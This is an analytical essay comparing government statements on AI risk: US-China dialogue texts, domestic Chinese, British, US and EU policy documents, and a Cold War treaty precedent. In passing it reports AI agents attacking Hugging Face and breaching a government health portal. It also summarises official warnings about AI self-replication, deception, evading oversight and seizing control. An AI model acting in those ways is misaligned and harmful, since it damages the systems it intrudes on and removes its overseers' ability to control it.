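On 17 May, after Trump's trip to Beijing, the White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) listing deals for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". It opened with an agreement to build a relationship "of strategic stability". Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo spoke of developing AI and governing it better but did not mention any dangers.

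Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to aisafetychina, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since their Geneva meeting two years earlier.

The new AI talks began as part of the trade negotiations. Chinese and American trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and China's commerce ministry announced that they had held a first session on AI there. Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi's state visit began on 23 September. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its list of eight points the next day.

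On 10 November Bessent spoke about the dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither subject appears in the September texts. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

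| Occasion | Official announcement | Claims by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China's foreign ministry: the two governments will hold talks on AI | Bessent: talks on "AI protocols" are a major achievement |
| Washington, September | Matching American and Chinese texts on a dialogue and an incident channel | Trump: Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence" |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November | None | The two sides will compare methods of testing models |
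| Shenzhen, 19 November | A declaration with Russia that does not mention AI | Bessent: Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions |

### The September texts side by side

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage in full. The Chinese government's English version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

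| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Their content | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Accidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
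| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to say "SI" | Nothing |

The passages are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Both governments make the same three points in the same order, and both use the phrase "the next exchange will occur". Translators working separately would be very unlikely to produce such a close match, so officials almost certainly agreed on an English text. The small difference over the date seems insignificant, since China's commerce ministry later spoke of a session before the end of November.

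The agreed part contains very little about danger. At Lima the two governments had at least affirmed a principle, but in September 2026 they agreed only to exchange views and named no risk. The word "incidents" implies that both think something could go wrong with AI, but it could cover a faulty trading program as well as a system that has escaped its developers' control. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel.

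### "Super Intelligence" or AI?

Translation does not explain why the names differ. Chinese has a term for superintelligence, 超级智能, but the Chinese-language list that Xinhua published uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, 人工智能. The Chinese government's English version also uses "AI".

Branding explains the American wording much better. Trump announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. He complained that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field, and the warnings he ridiculed at the UN the same day were about such systems. Trump applied the term to all AI, including programs that recommend films.

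The choice of name is almost no evidence of what the administration believes, because a worried administration might have chosen it to stress how powerful AI could become, and an unworried one might have chosen it as an advertisement. The name also makes later American texts harder to interpret. If an American official promises to keep "SI" under human control, they could mean a machine that might outwit its makers or a program that sorts job applications. Searches of American documents for references to superintelligence will now return many that have nothing to do with the older meaning.

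The White House also claimed that China had accepted the term "super intelligence" in place of "AI". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. A Chinese spokesperson replied that China respected the American choice of words and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Beijing neither confirmed nor denied the agreement, and its own texts kept the old term.

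### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

On 20 November, after returning from Asia, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule for military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes several versions of the rule from that interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human.

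These versions would permit different things. A drone that finds a truck and destroys it with no further order from anyone breaks a rule about "any" military decision, but may well be allowed under a rule about "major" operations. An agreed text would avoid this discrepancy.

Every version goes further than the Lima affirmation by covering conventional as well as nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's target list is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

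The agreement does not appear in any written statement issued after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Neither VOA nor Reuters quotes a Chinese official confirming or denying it, nor does Bloomberg's report, published in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Trump and Xi did issue a joint text with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. In the last, the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That point has no sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, though one would have fitted there. Trump's government had endorsed such a sentence in its joint speech with Britain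 and France in 2025, and Xi had endorsed one at Lima.

Russia had not, and its presence may be enough to explain the omission. The declaration was also undemanding. Putin told reporters that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The missing sentence is therefore only weak evidence against Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi had said to each other.

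The joint declaration is the strongest evidence here, followed by the matching September texts. Bessent's interview is much weaker than either, because it is reliable about what Xi agreed to only if Bessent understood him correctly and did not embellish.

Bessent had a reason to exaggerate the understanding, because he leads the dialogue for the American side and had presented the understanding as a major achievement of a trip that The Korea Times judged to have produced "few tangible victories". If Sartori's argument about reputation is right, he also had a reason to be careful, because he would soon face Chinese negotiators who knew what Xi had said. But China's handling of the "super intelligence" claim suggested that it would not publicly embarrass him for exaggerating.

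Bayes' rule can show roughly how strong the claim is as evidence. As an example with invented figures, say an observer had put the chance of such an agreement at Shenzhen at 20 per cent. The observer also thinks Bessent would be 90 per cent likely to announce an agreement if Xi did agree, and 30 per cent likely to announce one if Xi only said something polite about human responsibility. The announcement then raises the observer's estimate to 43 per cent.

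China's silence again lowers the estimated probability that the two sides agreed. Assuming China would leave a real agreement unmentioned half the time and let a false claim pass without comment 90 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 29 per cent. If the Chinese government had published the rule in its own readout, as it did with the Lima affirmation, the observer could have been almost certain that the two sides had agreed.

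Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times. Bloomberg cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. These remarks are compatible with Bessent's, but neither repeats his claim about military decisions. The three accounts make it likely that the presidents discussed limits on AI, but the content of any agreement remains uncertain.

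If Bessent was right, Washington accepted a broad principle in private with China after declining to endorse general principles on military AI in the UN and at A Coruña. That would suggest it had objected to the forum, or to being held to a published text, more than to the idea that people should stay in charge.

### Racing and guardrails in the same weeks

Weeks before the September summit, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so the United States would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Just before the meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

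Trump changed his description of China's position within the week. According to *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters at the White House that the Chinese wanted to halt America's progress because America was so far ahead. He added that the two sides had not spent much time on the subject, although China's spokesperson described the discussion as in-depth. These remarks are good evidence of Trump's attitude but not of Xi's.

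Xi's own words were more cautious. At the White House on 24 September, he said that the two countries had the responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". This is closer to the control clause in the Bletchley Declaration than anything China's delegate is reported to have said at Bletchley, and it came from the head of state. Yet China trails the United States in AI and would gain if the Americans slowed down, so in the Crawford–Sobel model listeners should discount its warnings, as Trump evidently did. Xi's sentence did not reach the agreed text either, though Bessent used a similar phrase about human judgment in his November speech. Perhaps Chinese officials proposed the sentence in September and the Americans refused, or nobody tried to include it.

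In November, in the same week as the Shenzhen meetings, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to chips and restricted renting computing power from abroad. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to Bloomberg the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's department had therefore drafted restrictions on Chinese AI while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with China. He saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

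The restrictions don't show that the talks were insincere, because a government can race to build AI and still fear accidents. But the danger Bessent was willing to describe in public was a rival's misuse of AI, and his CNBC remarks about the American lead are consistent with a government that fears only misuse by China.

In his remarks at the Shenzhen summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements" and said "we have to be careful". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The concession is slight evidence that he sees some risk, since the leader of the country with the strongest AI companies gains nothing obvious by making it. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, offered another explanation for Trump's openness to talks,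 which is that he is confident the United States is ahead and so has more room to approve them. If Chan is right, Trump's willingness to talk is little evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

### What an incident channel costs

Governments can announce an incident channel as easily as they can endorse a declaration. In mid-November, seven weeks after the announcement, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that the two countries were still setting up the channel.

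Building a working warning system would take considerably more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules at home requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other side about something it has not heard of. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for sending a warning and assign technical staff. He suggested that one trigger might be an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. OpenAI's agents had done something similar in July when they attacked Hugging Face, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

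Using the channel could be the most damaging part for a government, because a warning tells a rival that a domestic company has lost control of something and may reveal what the system can do. An invented case shows when a government would still send one. Suppose an American AI agent gets into the computers of a Chinese power company, and American officials find out first. Warning Beijing would do Washington 5 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. If Washington says nothing and China discovers the intrusion, China may treat it as an attack, which would do Washington 50 units of harm.

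If Washington would lose 5 by warning and 50 by being found out after staying silent, it does better to warn when the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. If the warning would also expose a secret capability, raising the loss from warning to 30, the chance of discovery would have to be above 60 per cent. A working channel would therefore mostly carry news that the other side was likely to learn anyway, though that would still be useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, said that without such a link it is unclear how either government could assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

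The announcement is about as good evidence of what a government believes as a signature on a summit declaration, while a reporting law or a staffed office would be better evidence. Even then, a government may have reasons other than fear of accidents to keep talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports the argument of Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, that talking to Chinese officials gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI and helps it learn about vulnerabilities it might exploit. A government with that motive would attend every session whatever it thought of the risks.

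Unlike a general warning about AI, the September texts contain a date, so an outsider can check whether the governments met in November as they had said they would. Around 21 November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and that preparations were under way within the trade talks. It is unclear whether that session took place or produced anything.

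Even a successful session might not produce a text. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended a modest exchange of technical practices that would involve no negotiated agreement and leave out export controls. Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models resembles this exchange, although holding it within the trade talks makes export controls harder to exclude. If officials follow this advice, the evidence of what they learned will have to come from what each government then requires of its own companies.

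## Do governments say at home what they sign abroad?

When a government repeats a summit warning to its own officials, in its own language and without a foreign partner asking for it, that is better evidence of what it believes than its signature on the declaration. Only one government wrote the domestic document, so nobody had to soften it to keep 27 other signatories. Omissions from domestic documents are also more informative, because a government that signed a vague declaration may have wanted a stronger one, whereas a ministry chooses which dangers to leave out of its own plans.

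Governments also have to rank dangers in their domestic plans, because officials with a fixed budget must choose between flood defences and testing AI models. The signatories of a declaration can express concern about everything at once. Courtesy also matters less in domestic plans, since no ally would mind if a government left AI out of an emergency plan.

The test has limits, because domestic documents are also written for audiences. An agency that studies AI risk may get more money if ministers are frightened, and a ministry that courts investors has a reason to sound calm. Governments also keep some assessments secret, so one that publishes a mild document may hold a more alarming one in private.

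### China's framework

China's most detailed public list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, released the first version on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a copy of the official English text from a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Among the ethical risks near the end of the list, the committee warned that AI might in future copy itself, acquire resources on its own and try to take control from humans.

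That is far more explicit than the clause on "issues of control" that China endorsed at Bletchley. It is closer to the paragraph on models that evade human oversight in the Seoul ministers' statement, which was issued less than four months earlier without China's signature. Whatever China's reason for not signing, its officials probably did not find the danger absurd, since a state committee described it publicly the same year.

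TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, adding a finer classification of risks and a system for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the new version gave loss of control more prominence. A new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI opens with loss of control and calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

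Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese-language guide to the framework that the new version had brought existential risks into policy, and gave uncontrollable behaviour by AI as an example. He was writing for Chinese readers, so he had little reason to flatter foreign ones. Still, the rule about final authority could be aimed at officials who rely too much on software, and an off-switch would also help in an ordinary accident.

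The framework covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer see no sign that loss of control has become the most important. They conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs have mattered less. The framework is not binding, but TC260 turned parts of the first version into standards within about a year. The standards that have taken effect deal with labelling AI-generated content. A government that feared loss of control most would probably not have started with labelling, though labelling is also much easier to write rules for.

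### Party texts and emergency plans

The Communist Party's texts carry more authority than a standards committee's but are much less specific. At its third plenum in July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for an AI safety oversight system, in a passage on public security that also covered disasters, workplace accidents and food. Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable, and asked for early warning of risks and a system for responding to emergencies. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, so the word alone does not show whether the leadership means a model that misbehaves or one that an enemy attacks.

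In March 2026 China's legislature reviewed a draft of the country's fifteenth five-year plan, which combines "safe and orderly" development with AI Plus, a drive to put AI into every industry. According to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), AI Plus became a top national priority, with a target of integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The safety language has no number or date attached.

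Emergency plans are a harder test, because they assign work to particular officials. China's national emergency plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public-health crises and threats to social order, according to Chinascope's *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”*. None of these categories is specific to AI, and a system that escaped its developers would most naturally count as an accident. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added a plan to modernise emergency response by 2030. Its tasks concern workplace safety and disaster relief, according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026).

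TC260 has written one emergency guide specifically for generative AI. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and grades them partly by business losses. Officials have prepared most concretely for failures they already see, which fits what Sheehan and Singer found in the binding rules.

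How much this shows depends on whom TC260 was writing for. The committee wrote version 1.0 of the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text, and both versions came with an official English translation. The Cyberspace Administration, the regulator above TC260, also presented version 2.0 as a contribution to multilateral cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. An expert quoted by China Daily that November described it as a response to international ideas such as "trustworthy AI". The framework, like the initiative, could therefore have been written for foreign readers.

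Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. The regulator released it during its own cybersecurity week in mid-September rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China promoted a different initiative about spreading the use of AI. The contributors included Alibaba and Huawei, which would have to apply many of the countermeasures. Ten days after the release, TC260 was already recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard for grading risks.

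The researchers also suggest that loss of control would worry this government in particular, because an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. A government can have this fear without any opinion about human extinction. The Bletchley clause describes the same loss of control, so China's domestic documents support what it signed there.

### Why Britain renamed its institute

Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement on 11 February 2025. Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns. These are all forms of misuse, and the release does not mention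 losing control of AI. The government also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle gave Parliament a fuller account on 24 February. His written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), repeated the list of crimes and weapons but added a paragraph on risks "from the models themselves", saying that nobody knew their full extent and that Britain must not ignore them. Kyle (2025) made the same point in almost the same words to the chair of the Commons science committee that day. So the government left the danger that mattered most at Bletchley out of its description of the institute's purpose for security officials and the press, then included it for Parliament within ten days.

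The official reason for the new name was that it fitted the institute's existing work. Kyle said that this work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If both were right, the government changed the name to change how the institute looked. Vance had complained in Paris about censorship and ideological bias in AI, and a body that officially ignored both would be easier for his government to work with. Kyle's statement to Parliament also credited American companies with leading the way on security. No published document confirms that the government renamed the institute to make it easier for the Americans to work with, but the timing fits.

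The institute's later work is better evidence of what the government believes than its new name. In March 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute was studying both models' ability to evade human control and their tendency to act against their instructions, according to Parallel Parliament. The institute also ran the Alignment Project, a consortium that was distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals. If the government had stopped believing in the danger in February 2025, it could easily have dropped that work when it renamed the institute.

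### Britain's risk registers

The British government rates the likelihood and impact of dangers in its National Risk Register, which no declaration does. It publishes the register for emergency planners and businesses. The 2026 edition scores 87 standalone risks from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Likelihood covers the next five years, or the next two for a deliberate attack. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and has a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening.

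AI has no such score. The government has called it a "chronic" risk since the 2023 edition, as Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reported, and it assesses chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, by a separate method. In the 2026 guide, AI appears mainly as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier. Loss of control over AI is not among the new entries the guide describes or on its list of the most significant risks. That list includes a national power outage, which the government considers unlikely, so low probability alone would not keep a risk off it.

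The UK government's separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, focuses on frontier AI. It describes progress "outpacing safety measures" and discusses bias, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and an AI arms race, but its AI section does not name loss of control. A few months later, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. His wording is very close to Seoul's.

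Britain's science department also has an AI Risk Register that the public cannot read. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, did not promise that it would, but he said the department's register already included them, according to Parallel Parliament. This comes closer to the ideal test than anything else in the British record, because officials wrote that register for one another and no foreign government was involved. Jarvis did not say how likely or serious those officials thought the scenarios were.

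An example with invented figures shows how internal and public risk registers can shift an estimate of a government's concern in opposite directions. An observer initially sees a 30 per cent chance that Britain is worried about loss of control. If 60 per cent of worried governments would list that risk in an internal register, and 25 per cent of unworried ones would do so as a precaution, learning that Britain had listed it would raise the estimate to about 51 per cent. If 30 per cent of worried governments would put it among the headline risks in a public register, against 5 per cent of unworried ones, its absence from Britain's headline list would then lower the estimate to about 43 per cent. The internal entry counts for more than the public omission because even most worried governments would leave something so uncertain off a public list.

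British scientists and ministers also differed in how far they committed themselves. Around the time of Bletchley, a UK government science paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from badly controlled frontier AI, but added that many experts thought it highly unlikely. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that "many experts" took loss of control seriously, which left open whether the government did. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of possible futures for policymakers, opens with a notice that it is not a statement of policy. Documents like these show that officials were thinking about the subject, but they do not commit ministers to any view.

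### Burnham's warning and British law

The British government's language changed in the second half of 2026. Andy Burnham replaced his Labour colleague as prime minister in July, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans "must always retain control" over AI and that the world was nearing a tipping point where AI could improve itself without human direction. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

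Burnham based the warning on a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, which Downing Street then published. The institute wrote that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It added that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

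The letter is better evidence than the speech. Burnham wants other governments to sign a compact, so he has the same motive to sound alarmed as government A in the Crawford–Sobel model. The institute has a motive too, because a frightened prime minister is unlikely to cut its budget, and its staff may have expected the letter to become public. But if the institute had wanted only to alarm him, it probably wouldn't have stressed its uncertainty. The institute's conclusion is also more specific than Bletchley's "may arise", because it is about the current course of development and identifies the condition that would go wrong.

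Burnham's fears were also partly about misuse. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's welfare ministry to take some services offline, and he said that AI tools had enabled it. The government's most recent budget gave another £500 million to AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't show how much of that will go towards keeping control of advanced AI.

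The British government has been slower to legislate on AI than to warn about its risks. In March 2026 Narayan said the government would legislate only where the evidence showed serious gaps. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In early October Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as unable to agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

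Four days after that article, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, and argued that laws achieve little if the state cannot enforce them. The government then proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

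If the clause becomes law and ministers use it, it will be the nearest thing to a costly signal that Britain has produced, because the country is courting investment from the companies it would inspect. The clause had not become law by the end of November. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the missing powers in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including a legal right of access to models, compulsory reporting of incidents and the power to stop a dangerous system. In his statement twelve days later, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, so he was still relying on their consent.

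### From Biden's order to Trump's Action Plan

The Biden administration's domestic policy closely matched what it signed abroad. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. The order listed evading human control through deception among the abilities that would make a model dangerous. Ministers in Seoul accepted similar wording almost seven months later, and no earlier summit had adopted it. Complying was a small burden for the companies, but many of them were American, and the government gained nothing abroad by including the line about evading control.

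Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That July, his administration published its own policy, America's AI Action Plan. The plan is about winning the AI race, and most of its recommendations are for removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also acknowledges that developers do not fully understand how frontier models work, and it recommends a government research programme on interpreting and controlling them. It also recommends that federal experts test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making weapons of mass destruction.

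Those recommendations show that the administration saw some risks in AI, contrary to the simplest reading of Vance's speech in Paris. They present poorly understood models mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, where it has to be reliable, and misuse as a threat to national security. The plan does not warn that AI might escape its operators' control. Its wording differs from that of the Seoul text, which the United States had signed fourteen months earlier, and the obvious explanation is the change of president.

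The incidents of summer 2026 did not bring back the earlier language. Weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press. He was arguing about who should be in charge rather than how dangerous AI is, but his reported remarks at the UN and in Shenzhen that autumn also contained nothing like the Seoul wording.

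The US government has also renamed its institute. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit, and the Trump administration removed "Safety" from the name in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with a budget of about $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British figure about $80 million. The United States spends less despite having a far larger economy and most of the leading AI companies, so its government gives the subject less weight than Britain's does in spending as well as in words. Other American agencies also test models, so the gap is somewhat smaller than these budgets suggest.

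### The European Union's code of practice

The EU copied the Bletchley clause into the preamble to its AI Act of 2024. The preamble lists the dangers that "international approaches" had identified, first misuse and then "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Because the wording is copied, it is poor evidence that the EU reached an independent judgement. But the main text requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the preamble helps courts and regulators interpret those duties, so the phrase has a legal use that it did not have at the summit.

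In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, to show developers how to meet those duties. It names four risks that developers must always examine in their most capable models: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and the pursuit of power as possible sources. The code therefore ranks loss of control alongside weapons of mass destruction, higher than any Chinese or British public document does.

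Independent experts drafted the code, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of their groups, so the definition may reflect his views more than those of 27 governments, but the Commission and the member states' representatives approved the result. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it obeys the Act. Most of the developers it affects are American, so Europe gives up less by adopting the rule than Washington would by adopting a similar one.

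The EU signed the Paris statement five months before the code came out in July. The statement doesn't mention loss of control, but the code showed that European officials still cared about it.

### The four governments compared

In the table, a match means only that a government's domestic documents name the same danger as the summit text, whether or not the government ranks that danger highly or has acted on it.

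| Government | Summit wording | Domestic wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Signed Bletchley's "issues of control"; not on the Seoul lists | AI might try to take control (2024); humans keep final authority, with circuit breakers (2025) | Match, but binding rules put content control first |
| Britain, 2023–24 | Signed Bletchley and Seoul | Science paper: an existential threat cannot be ruled out, though many experts think it highly unlikely | Match |
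| Britain, 2025 to mid-2026 | Refused Paris, signed New Delhi | Risks "from the models themselves"; loss of control in an internal register but not among the main public risks | Match with the earlier signatures, in quieter language |
| Britain since July 2026 | Seeks a G20 compact | Humans "must always retain control"; ministers propose powers to inspect companies | Match, and much louder under a new prime minister of the same party |
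| United States under Biden | Signed Bletchley and Seoul | Executive order lists evasion of human control by deception | Match |
| United States under Trump | Refused Paris, signed New Delhi | Research on controlling models; tests for misuse; the president rejects guardrails | Diverges from Seoul; changed with the new administration |
| European Union | Signed Bletchley, Seoul and Paris | Loss of control is one of four risks that developers must examine | Match with Bletchley and Seoul; goes well beyond Paris |

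## Have low-cost declarations matched private beliefs in the past?

The private records behind the AI texts are mostly still closed. Britain normally releases government papers after about 20 years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s to read the Bletchley drafts. For some older texts, historians can use opened archives, leaders' memoirs and defectors' accounts to compare what governments signed with what they were thinking or doing at the time.

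### The Biological Weapons Convention

States that join the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on 10 April 1972, but they had opposite plans. Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The convention came into force in March 1975, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

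The Soviet biological weapons programme was by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency with at least 30,000 employees. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and began to describe the programme. Even then, Soviet officials including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, decided to keep hiding it, according to Kremlin documents that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published in translation.

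Anyone who took the Soviet signature as evidence of restraint was therefore wrong. Soviet leaders probably did believe that germ weapons were dangerous, since they would hardly have spent so much on weapons they expected to be useless, and that belief gave them a reason to build. The signatories declared in the preamble that using such weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The Soviet programme shows that a government can endorse a warning about a technology, believe the warning, and still race to acquire the technology.

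Soviet leaders might also have cheated because they thought the Americans were cheating, and American agencies had spread disinformation that could have encouraged this suspicion. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists from the programme, and concluded in his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), that the disinformation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He found no mention of the disinformation in the Central Committee papers he had seen, but those date from 1986 to 1992, so the evidence about what leaders were thinking in 1971 comes mainly from interviews.

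Signing was easy partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed a text without two provisions in Britain's draft, on-site inspection and a ban on research. The Americans accepted the change after giving up their own programme, so dropping inspection was not proof of bad faith. But it made the treaty almost as attractive to a cheat as to an honest government. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer saw a 50 per cent chance that a government would comply, and that 95 per cent of honest governments would sign. If 80 per cent of cheats would also sign a treaty without inspections, a signature would raise the observer's estimate only to 54 per cent, compared with 83 per cent if inspections left only 20 per cent of cheats willing to sign.

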